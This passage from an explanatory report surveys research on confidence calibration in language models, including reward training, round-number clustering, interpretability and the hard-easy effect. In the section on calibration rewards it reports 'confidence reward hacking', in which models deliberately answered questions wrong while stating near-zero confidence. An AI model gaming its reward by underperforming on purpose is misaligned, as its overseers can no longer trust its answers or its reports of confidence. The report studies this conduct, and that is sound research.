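These results make the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues look smaller. The bias in the reward model matters most when the model writes confidence scores during training, because the reward model has a number to score only then. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary instructions, as did Leng and colleagues in ordinary PPO, and RLHF barely changed ECE in either case. Zhu and colleagues also measured token probabilities, which this bias might not affect, and ran RLHF with LoRA, the same lightweight method that had limited the damage from instruction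 tuning.

Heavier training on preferences can distort token probabilities too. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what they call preference collapse. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A to response B. A model that matched them would give A 70 percent of the probability it divides between the two, but preference training tends to push A's share well above that. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect appears on exam questions, where the model puts nearly all the probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs from 0.14 to 0.20, and further training on questions with known answers lowered these to between 0.02 and 0.07.

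How much overconfidence RLHF adds therefore seems to depend on how hard developers train and on whether the training responses include confidence scores, and companies rarely publish either detail. The effect may also reverse on some subjects, since some researchers think post-training makes models too cautious when forecasting public events.

### Rewards for correct answers alone

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives the final answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, so there is no reward model to be biased. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this kind of scoring still encourages overconfident answers. Like most exams, it gives nothing for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's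 birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30 percent chance of being right. The table compares the average reward when training rewards only correctness with the average when training also subtracts the answer's Brier score. The table treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

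| Response | Average reward, correctness alone | With Brier penalty, if right | With Brier penalty, if wrong | Average reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Answer, 100% sure | 0.30 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Answer, 60% sure | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Answer, 30% sure | 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Answer, 10% sure | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

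When training rewards only correctness, guessing always beats abstaining, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. This reward therefore doesn't directly push stated confidence up, but it also does nothing to keep it accurate as the rest of the model changes.

Training does act directly on token probabilities. A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times and raises the probability of the answers that beat the group's average. If six of eight attempts are right, it makes those six more likely, and nothing in the reward counteracts this until the model always answers correctly. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that a model can reach the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, but that spreading it over several correct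 responses would earn just as much.

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a hard school competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They report that calibration worsened, with positive calibration error, a measure of overconfidence, rising from 0.312 to 0.362. Those two values match their results for token probabilities, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. They also measured stated confidence on the same problems.

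| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both signals because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Ma and colleagues define positive calibration error as the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins. By that definition it cannot exceed ECE, but it does in the second row. They apparently calculated it differently, perhaps by averaging over only the answers in those bins, so the rise to 0.362 is hard to interpret. The fall in AUROC is clearer and means that, after RLVR, the model's stated confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones barely more often than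 chance.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence on stated confidence. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correctness alone on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, which left room for doubt on many questions. The trained model answered 63 percent correctly. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always stated 100 percent confidence would get these same scores, so the trained model was apparently doing so nearly every time.

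On six other datasets, from trivia to graduate-level science, the training raised confidence but hardly changed accuracy, which went from 53.3 to 53.9 percent. ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again equal to the error rate.

### Rewards that include a calibration penalty

The last column of the payoff table shows how a Brier penalty changes the incentives. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the average reward is

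$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so the best number to state is the true probability. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues proved both properties and named the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0 percent confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Adding a reward for correctness does not always prevent it. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 30 percent chance of being right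 earns −0.31 on average, while a deliberate mistake with confidence near zero earns about 0. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on such rewards sometimes learned to answer selected questions wrong on purpose, whereas RLCR's combination of a correctness reward and the Brier penalty resisted this.

Kalai and colleagues' exam argument leads to nearly the same reward. They proposed giving 0 for abstaining and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a threshold $t$. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a reward of this kind evenly over all thresholds, which gives the reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty. Tan and colleagues show that weighting the thresholds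 differently changes the penalties for overstating or understating confidence, but not which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward. In their experiments, models trained with heavier penalties for overconfidence tended to be less confident, which could suit a developer who worries most about false accusations.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the Brier penalty worked very well on the task they trained on and only partly elsewhere.

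| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The trained model's ECE on unfamiliar tasks is 0.21, about half the base model's but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. It also got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which shows that the training did more than lower every confidence score. On a new task, a user could put some trust in how the model ranks its answers, but shouldn't assume that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

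Ma and colleagues found that the Brier penalty can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved 32.8 percent of AIME 2024 problems after RLCR and 40.0 percent after ordinary GRPO with the same request for a confidence score. They argue that in an overconfident model, the changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, so improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration.

Their alternative, DCPO, scores the two parts of the output separately. The reasoning and answer are rewarded for correctness, and the confidence number is rewarded for being close to a target. That target is halfway between the result of the current attempt and the share of the model's eight attempts that were right. Across the five sets of mathematics problems, the model trained with DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8 percent and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5 percent and 0.139 for RLCR. Tan and colleagues point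 out that a reward based on the absolute gap between confidence and target is not a proper scoring rule, so DCPO lacks RLCR's guarantee. The models were also tested only on the kind of problem they were trained on, mathematics or code, so the results give little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Even within mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 5 percent of the AIME 2024 problems after DCPO and had an ECE of 0.367 on them.

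*RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the combination of correctness and Brier penalty and adds confidence that the model states during its reasoning. Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues got their results with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

All of these methods also need a label for each training answer, and a calibration reward teaches the model to predict that label. If the labels mark only confirmed frauds, the model learns to state the chance of a confirmed fraud, which is too low an estimate of the chance of fraud when many frauds stay hidden.

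### Where the number comes from inside the network

Several research groups have looked inside the network for the source of overconfidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with about 3 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and then stated a confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and compared how strongly the network favored high numbers over low ones with each answer.

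Swapping in the right answer raised the model's preference for high numbers in some cases, hardly changed it in others, and sharply lowered it in the rest. Zhao and colleagues focused on the last group, where the preference had been stronger with the model's own wrong answer than with the right one. They traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 1 percent of the total, removed 74 to 79 percent of the preference for high numbers. Most of the top ten components were the same across three question sets, which suggests a general mechanism.

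Adjusting those components while the model stated its confidence lowered ECE on the trivia set PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama. In a check on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. Zhao and colleagues measured these large effects with ECE and the Brier score, which can't rule out that the adjustment simply lowered every stated confidence. They also chose the components from cases in which the model preferred its own wrong answer, so part of what they found may be a preference for familiar wording.

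Models may be particularly bad at expressing doubt in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of them, the clues left two boxes possible. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of these when it could use words such as "might", in 27 percent when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80 percent when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

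The model seemed to express certainty by default, with a small group of internal features making it say "might" when the clues called for it. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of the 34 errors in words, but only 1 of the 241 errors in scores. The model gave almost all its probability to the score of 5, and the features that expressed doubt in words could not change this. The comparison isn't quite even, because the model had to give its score without first writing an answer.

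A model's stated confidence may also depend little on the answer it gave. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 30 answers to each question from the same model, put each answer into the prompt in turn, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible confidence scores. These probabilities barely changed from one answer to another in a large share of comparisons, though a minority differed a lot. Some of the sampled answers may have been near-duplicates, which would make the effect look stronger. But the researchers also traced how information flowed through the network and found that the confidence score drew less on the answer than on the question.

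If a model's stated confidence depends mainly on the question, it can reflect how hard the question looks but not whether the answer is wrong. The invoice model might state 90 percent for "fraud" and 90 percent for "no fraud" on the same invoices. Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B suggest that confidence depends more on the answer, because an assessment the model stored just after answering controlled the number it stated. Their model was about three times as large, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the stored assessment is partly an impression of the question.

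Seo and colleagues then used only TriviaQA to train the models to state high confidence in a right answer and low confidence in a wrong answer to the same question. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.51 to 0.69 and ECE fell from 0.269 to 0.086. Mistral 7B improved much less, with ECE on MMLU falling from 0.353 to 0.287. ConfTuner, which trains on the Brier score and doesn't specifically teach models to base their confidence on the answer, did about as well overall and better in some cases. Ignoring the answer when stating confidence is therefore a plausible cause of overconfidence in models of this size, but probably not the only one.

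## Why the answers are so often 90, 95 or 100

When language models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use only a few of the 101 whole numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and the school mathematics test GSM8K, and to state their confidence on this scale. The table averages the results over the three tests.

| Model | Commonest number | Share of replies | Right when giving it | Share of the three commonest numbers | Different numbers used |
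|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 17 |

Every model's accuracy was lower than the confidence it stated most often, by 10 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 29 for Qwen3 30B. Dai and Wang used a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives its most likely number, and this probably accounts for some of the clustering. But at a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five in 88 percent of its replies on MMLU.

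The exact percentages deserve caution, because some of these figures can't all be right. By Dai and Wang's numbers, more than half of Gemini's wrong answers on each test got a confidence of 100, so no right answer could have scored higher. Its AUROC could therefore be at most about 0.64 on any of the tests, yet they report an average of 0.79. They also give GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 78 percent on GSM8K, where Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, measured 94 percent for the much older GPT-4. And in all six models, accuracy at the most common confidence score falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, which would be a remarkable coincidence in real measurements.

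The clustering is much better established, because other researchers have found it with other models and questions. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence on GSM8K was mostly between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of five. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and gave 95 in more than half of its replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed similar clustering, and the pattern appeared in both models with reasoning on or off.

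### What happens when the scale changes

Dai and Wang's comparison of several scales suggests that models partly work out a probability and convert it to the scale the user asked for, and partly default to familiar numbers. Conversion alone would make the numbers change predictably with the scale, whereas a model that mostly defaulted to familiar numbers would keep using them when the scale changed.

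On one scale, 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, so a model that would normally say 90 should have said 96. Dai and Wang measured how much of the scale the middle 90 percent of replies covered. For GPT-5.2, this was 12.4 percent of the ordinary 0-to-100 scale, or about 12 points. On the shorter scale, its replies would have covered about 5 points if it had converted its confidence correctly, and about 12 if it had repeated its old numbers. They covered 7.2 percent of that scale, or less than 3 points. Dai and Wang take such crowding near the top as a sign that models prefer certain numbers. The result shows that GPT-5.2 failed to convert its confidence, but not that it was repeating a fixed stock of numbers. A milder change, to a scale from 20 to 100, made little difference to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

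The scale from 0 to 73 is a better test of habit, because multiples of five have no special meaning on a scale where 70 corresponds to 96 percent and 65 to 89 percent. Only 15 of the 74 numbers, or 20 percent, are multiples of five, but they made up 71 to 83 percent of each model's replies. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58 to 68 percent, and 9 to 21 percent of replies fell clearly outside the range. Models do adapt to an unusual scale, since nearly all replies on the 0 to 73 scale stayed within its limits, but they mostly choose round numbers. Many people would probably do the same, so a preference for round numbers doesn't prove that the models made no self-assessment.

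There is also direct evidence that models assess their own answers. When Merdjanovska and colleagues removed the film-review judgments with the lowest confidence, accuracy rose among the rest, and it rose again when they removed the next-lowest group. Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's stated confidence by copying internal activity from one case to another, which would have had no effect if the number were pure habit. Most likely, habit limits a model to a few numbers and self-assessment helps it choose among them.

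A scale from 0 to 20 might suit a model that answers only in multiples of five, because each step is worth five percentage points and the model would lose no precision. Dai and Wang report that this scale lowered ECE in all six models, by 0.02 to 0.04, and they recommend it over the usual scale from 0 to 100. It also seems to have weakened the preference for round numbers. In Llama 4 Maverick, the token probability on multiples of five fell from 92 percent on the usual scale to 67 percent on the shorter one. Dai and Wang attribute this to a shortage of round numbers on the shorter scale, but 5 of its 21 numbers are multiples of five, a slightly larger share than on the usual scale. The change is easy to try, but the problems with their figures make it unwise to count on the improvement. Merdjanovska and colleagues also still found clustering on a scale from 0 to 9, so a short scale doesn't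 eliminate it.

### Whether models copy the way people write percentages

Xiong and colleagues suggested that models imitate how people talk about confidence. They based this on *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which counted how often each percentage appeared in the Pile, a public collection of text widely used to train language models. The counts peaked at multiples of five, with especially high peaks at 50, 95 and 100.

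This fits how often models give round numbers, but it explains less well why they give high ones. Most percentages in ordinary text don't express how sure the writer is. Zhou and colleagues mention "100% organic" and the "95% confidence interval" of scientific papers as likely sources of the peaks. Frequency alone would lead models to say 50 very often, yet 50 was not among the eight numbers that Qwen3-32B used.

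The way people use "100%" is a bigger problem for the idea that models are imitating ordinary writing. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of 100 uses in online questions and answers, leaving out computer code. In 44 of them the writer negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. A model that learned from such posts would associate "100%" with doubt, and GPT-3 may have done so to some extent. Zhou and colleagues tested it by putting phrases such as "I'm 100% sure it's" before the answer. In 21 of 28 comparisons, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability than when the same phrase contained 90% instead. Imitation seems a poor explanation for a model that gives 100 as its confidence in most of its replies. The reward models that favored high confidence scores, described in the previous section, are a more plausible cause.

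Dai and Wang cite token probabilities as further support for the copying explanation. In two open models, multiples of five had about the same share of the token probability as of the replies. But replies are generated from token probabilities, so the two would match whatever had caused the preference.

A more direct approach is to look for the training examples that influenced a confidence number. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this for open models with public training data in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. For each test question, they retrieved one group of ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and another ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the reply. They estimated each text's influence by checking whether training on it would push the model in the same direction as training on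 the confidence reply. If the first group had more influence than the second more often than not, its ratio of wins to losses would be above 1.

The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B and 1.42 for the smaller OLMo 2 7B, which means that text about confidence had more influence than text about the subject in the 13B model but less in the 7B model. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. This is weak evidence for copying in general, since the two models gave opposite results. The method also considers only texts with matching words, and it can't explain why a model answers 95 rather than 93.

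Cacioli (2026) ran a stronger test in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* by changing the numbers in the training data. Before this training, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7 percent of its replies to trivia questions. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other questions ten times each and turned the results into confidence labels, from 5 percent for no right answers to 95 percent for ten. The model got most questions right every time or wrong every time, so about 85 percent of the labels were either 5 or 95. After training on these labels, it stated 5 percent confidence for 494 of 1,000 new questions and 95 percent for 498.

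In an earlier attempt, Cacioli had kept only the questions for which the model's most frequent answer was right. Nearly all the labels were then high, and after training the model stated near-maximum confidence in 98.4 percent of its replies. The stated numbers followed the labels closely in both attempts, so copying can produce clusters. The experiments don't show that it produced the clusters in commercial models, whose training data are secret. When trained on both high and low labels, the model also learned to some extent when to use each number. It was right 77 percent of the time when it stated 95 percent confidence, and 22 percent of the time when it stated 5 percent. That result needs repeating, because it came from a change Cacioli made after the planned experiment had failed, and the model's accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent.

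### A model that is nearly always 99 percent sure

Stated confidence can cluster so tightly that it becomes useless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the language model, with about 3 billion parameters, that Apple builds into its devices and lets outside developers use in their apps. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100, so at least 88 percent of its ratings must have been above 90.

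Apple's model had an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance, and an ECE of 0.701. Pandey and colleagues point out that the ECE is partly mechanical, since a model that is always nearly certain has an ECE close to its error rate. The AUROC is therefore more informative here. Three open models of similar size had similar AUROCs, between 0.47 and 0.52, on the same questions.

These models may still contain usable information about their errors. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's model each question several times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. This gave an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on school mathematics, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for stated confidence on the same questions. Cacioli found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B before retraining it. A simple classifier that read the network's activity at the end of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.837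 at a middle layer, compared with 0.554 for the stated number. An app developer who sees "99 percent" on every answer should therefore ignore the number, but could still get some indication of reliability by repeating the question and checking whether the answers agree.

### Rounded numbers can be well calibrated

Apple's model had both faults, but a model can round nearly every number and still be fairly well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often models rounded their stated probabilities when they guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. A probability counted as rounded if it was a multiple of 5 percent. If a model chose whole percentages at random, about 21 percent of its replies would count as rounded.

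| Model | Rounded replies | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0% | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0% | 0.031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 0.098 |
| OpenAI o3 | 69.8% | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.8% | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.085 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 100% | 0.267 |

Rounding to the nearest 5 percent moves a number by at most 2.5 points, so by itself it can add no more than 0.025 to ECE. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash but was better calibrated. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 both rounded every time, yet Haiku's ECE was three times as high. Haiku's ECE was high mainly because its confidence averaged 80 percent when its guesses had a 53 percent chance of being close enough.

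Models that rounded less tended to be better calibrated on this test, but the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 96 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.08, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded 74 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.15. Gemini's rounding also varied with the task. It always rounded when judging prepared answers, some of them deliberately false, but showed no preference for round numbers on lifespans, where it could often recall an actuarial figure. This suggests that models round when they have only a general impression of how sure they are, and give exact numbers when they have something to calculate from.

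A model whose stated confidence is more clustered can still be better calibrated. In *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored how evenly stated confidence was spread, from 0 when every reply falls in the same tenth of the scale to 1 when all ten tenths are equally common. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 2 7B scored 0.52 and the larger Llama 2 70B scored 0.29, so the larger model's stated confidence was more clustered. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower, at 0.07 compared with 0.21 for the smaller model.

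This is probably because the larger model's accuracy, 71 percent against 53, had risen closer to the confidence levels it usually stated. Zhang and colleagues observe that stated confidence generally looks better calibrated when accuracy is between 70 and 90 percent, because models often state numbers such as 80 and 90. Xiong and colleagues found an extreme example in GPT-4, which stated 100 percent on every GSM8K problem when they asked it to reason step by step. Since it got 93.6 percent of them right, its ECE was only 0.064. Stating 100 percent every time would produce a much higher ECE on harder problems. A low ECE on easy questions may therefore mean only that the model's accuracy happened to be close to the number it usually states.

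### What clustering does to a cutoff

Suppose the accountant investigates every finding of fraud at or above a cutoff, and the invoice model's numbers cluster the way GPT-5.2's did. GPT-5.2 gave multiples of five in 94.2 percent of its replies, so at most 5.8 percent can lie between 91 and 94. Out of 1,000 findings, raising the cutoff from 91 to 95 would remove at most 58. Raising it again to 96 would remove about 420 more. The accountant would therefore have much less work if the rule were "more than 95" instead of "at least 95".

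The cutoff someone needs may not exist. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' film-review test, setting aside the least confident 23.6 percent of Qwen3-32B's judgments left the rest 97.9 percent accurate. A user who wanted 98 percent accuracy had to move to the next confidence level the model used, which meant setting aside 39.7 percent. The user could set aside a random share of the judgments between those two cutoffs, but that would only control the workload, not pick out the doubtful cases.

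When token probabilities are available, they can break up the clusters. Before a model writes "95", it gives a probability to every digit that could come first and then to every digit that could come second. Merdjanovska and colleagues use the average digit in each position instead of the one the model wrote:

$$\text{confidence}=10\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{first digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{second digit}=d)$$

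If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, it contributes 88. If the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, it contributes 3.5, and the confidence is 91.5. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which isn't quite true, but the first digit affects the result far more than the second.

On the film reviews, this raised the number of different confidence values from eight to 630, giving the user many more places to put the cutoff. The user could then reach 98 percent accuracy by setting aside 28.1 percent of the judgments instead of 39.7 percent. Over four sets of questions, however, average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234, so the model remained almost as overconfident as before.

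Clustering can also mislead researchers who compare confidence methods. A common score is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers set aside. Many researchers join the available points with straight lines, which gives a method credit for cutoffs it doesn't offer. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods this way, the best, with a score of 0.808, was asking the model four times and counting how often the answers agreed. But four replies allow only a handful of confidence values, and with steps instead of straight lines, the method's score fell to 0.683, the lowest of the five.

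A user who can't see token probabilities can ask for the answer and the confidence several times and average the confidence numbers. With four replies, this method scored 0.734 on the stepped curve, almost the same as the digit method's 0.736, but it costs about four times as much to run.

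## Exam questions, lifespans and the effect of difficulty

Models mostly state the same few high confidence levels, so their calibration depends on how hard the questions are. To measure how much, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and got 79 percent of the questions right.

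Those two levels are hard to reproduce from the study's results for the separate sets, which average 81 percent confidence and 72 percent accuracy when weighted by the number of questions. But the models are 9 points overconfident by either calculation. The table gives averages over the eleven models for five of the sets.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
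| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a prepared answer is correct | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| SciQ | School science, four options | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a US college entrance test | 82% | 94% | −12 |

On the sixth set, LifeEval, confidence was 7 points too high. The models were underconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN, so the overall figure depends on the mix of questions. About two thirds of the questions came from BoolQ and HaluEval. A study made up mostly of reading comprehension would have found that language models are underconfident.

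The logic puzzles show that difficulty also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each solved 95 to 97 percent of them, and none was more than 5 points overconfident. The other seven models solved 29 to 45 percent and were 26 to 55 points overconfident. Average stated confidence was 89 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 98 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was right nearly three times as often. These results cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues dropped every puzzle that any model failed to answer in a readable form.

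On HaluEval, the models judged answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false. A model that could perfectly tell the true answers from the false ones would average 52 percent confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96 percent, so it must have averaged at least 91 percent on the false answers. The prompt may have contributed, since it presented every answer as the model's own, which tends to raise stated confidence. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged only 60 percent with the same prompt.

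The answer format may explain some of the underconfidence. On SciQ and SAT-EN, the models had to divide 100 percent among four options. A model that puts 3 percent on each of the other three options has 91 percent left for the one it chooses, which was the average confidence on SciQ. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the models divided their confidence in the same way on the logic puzzles.

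Subtracting 9 points from every stated confidence would be a poor correction, because it would move the average confidence of OpenAI's o3 further from its accuracy on all six sets. The model was at most 2 points overconfident on any set, and it was 22 points underconfident on SAT-EN.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are underconfident on easy ones. This can happen without any general bias toward certainty if confidence is only loosely related to difficulty.

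Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, which a model gets right 90 percent of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that the model correctly classifies 75 percent of each kind as easy or hard. Of the 100 questions it classifies as easy, 75 are easy and 25 are hard, so it gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 percent of them right. By the same calculation, it gets 60 percent right among the questions it classifies as hard. If its stated confidence is 80 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

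| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 that look easy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| The 100 that look hard | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| The 100 that are easy | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| The 100 that are hard | 50% | 65% | +15 |

All four rows describe the same 200 answers, so a model can show a hard-easy effect and still have an ECE of 0. The effect does no harm to someone whose cases have the same mix of difficulty, but it matters when the cases are mostly hard or mostly easy. If the accountant sends the model only the invoices that the staff couldn't figure out, nearly all of them will be hard, and findings at "80 percent" will be right about half the time.

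A harder test also makes this model overconfident overall. With 150 hard questions and 50 easy ones, it would average 67.5 percent confidence and 60 percent accuracy. Michael and colleagues think part of the 9-point excess in their study arose this way, because the questions happened to be difficult. They attribute the rest to models lacking relevant facts, with no sign that anything is missing.

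Models' stated confidence may track difficulty even more loosely than people's does. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy, so something other than difficulty was affecting the confidence. Asking for the confidence first, and for the answer in a separate prompt, reduced overconfidence on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also made stated confidence vary more with difficulty. This method is easy to try, but the accountant can't use a confidence stated before the answer to tell that one particular finding is wrong.

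A model may also misjudge difficulty because it makes the same mistake every time. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a factual multiple-choice question right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' real accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how strongly a model's answers concentrated on one option, so a question looks easy if the model always gives the same wrong answer to it.

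Such questions aren't rare. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further attempts. Sonnet made eight and repeated two. Checking whether repeated answers agree worked fairly well for Apple's small model, but it would have missed these six repeated errors.

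### How LifeEval measures difficulty

The exam sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from difficulty alone. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while holding everything else constant. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. In the study's example, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the model guesses 78 and gives a 35 percent chance of being within five years.

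The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. They give the chance $q_i(s)$ that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years is

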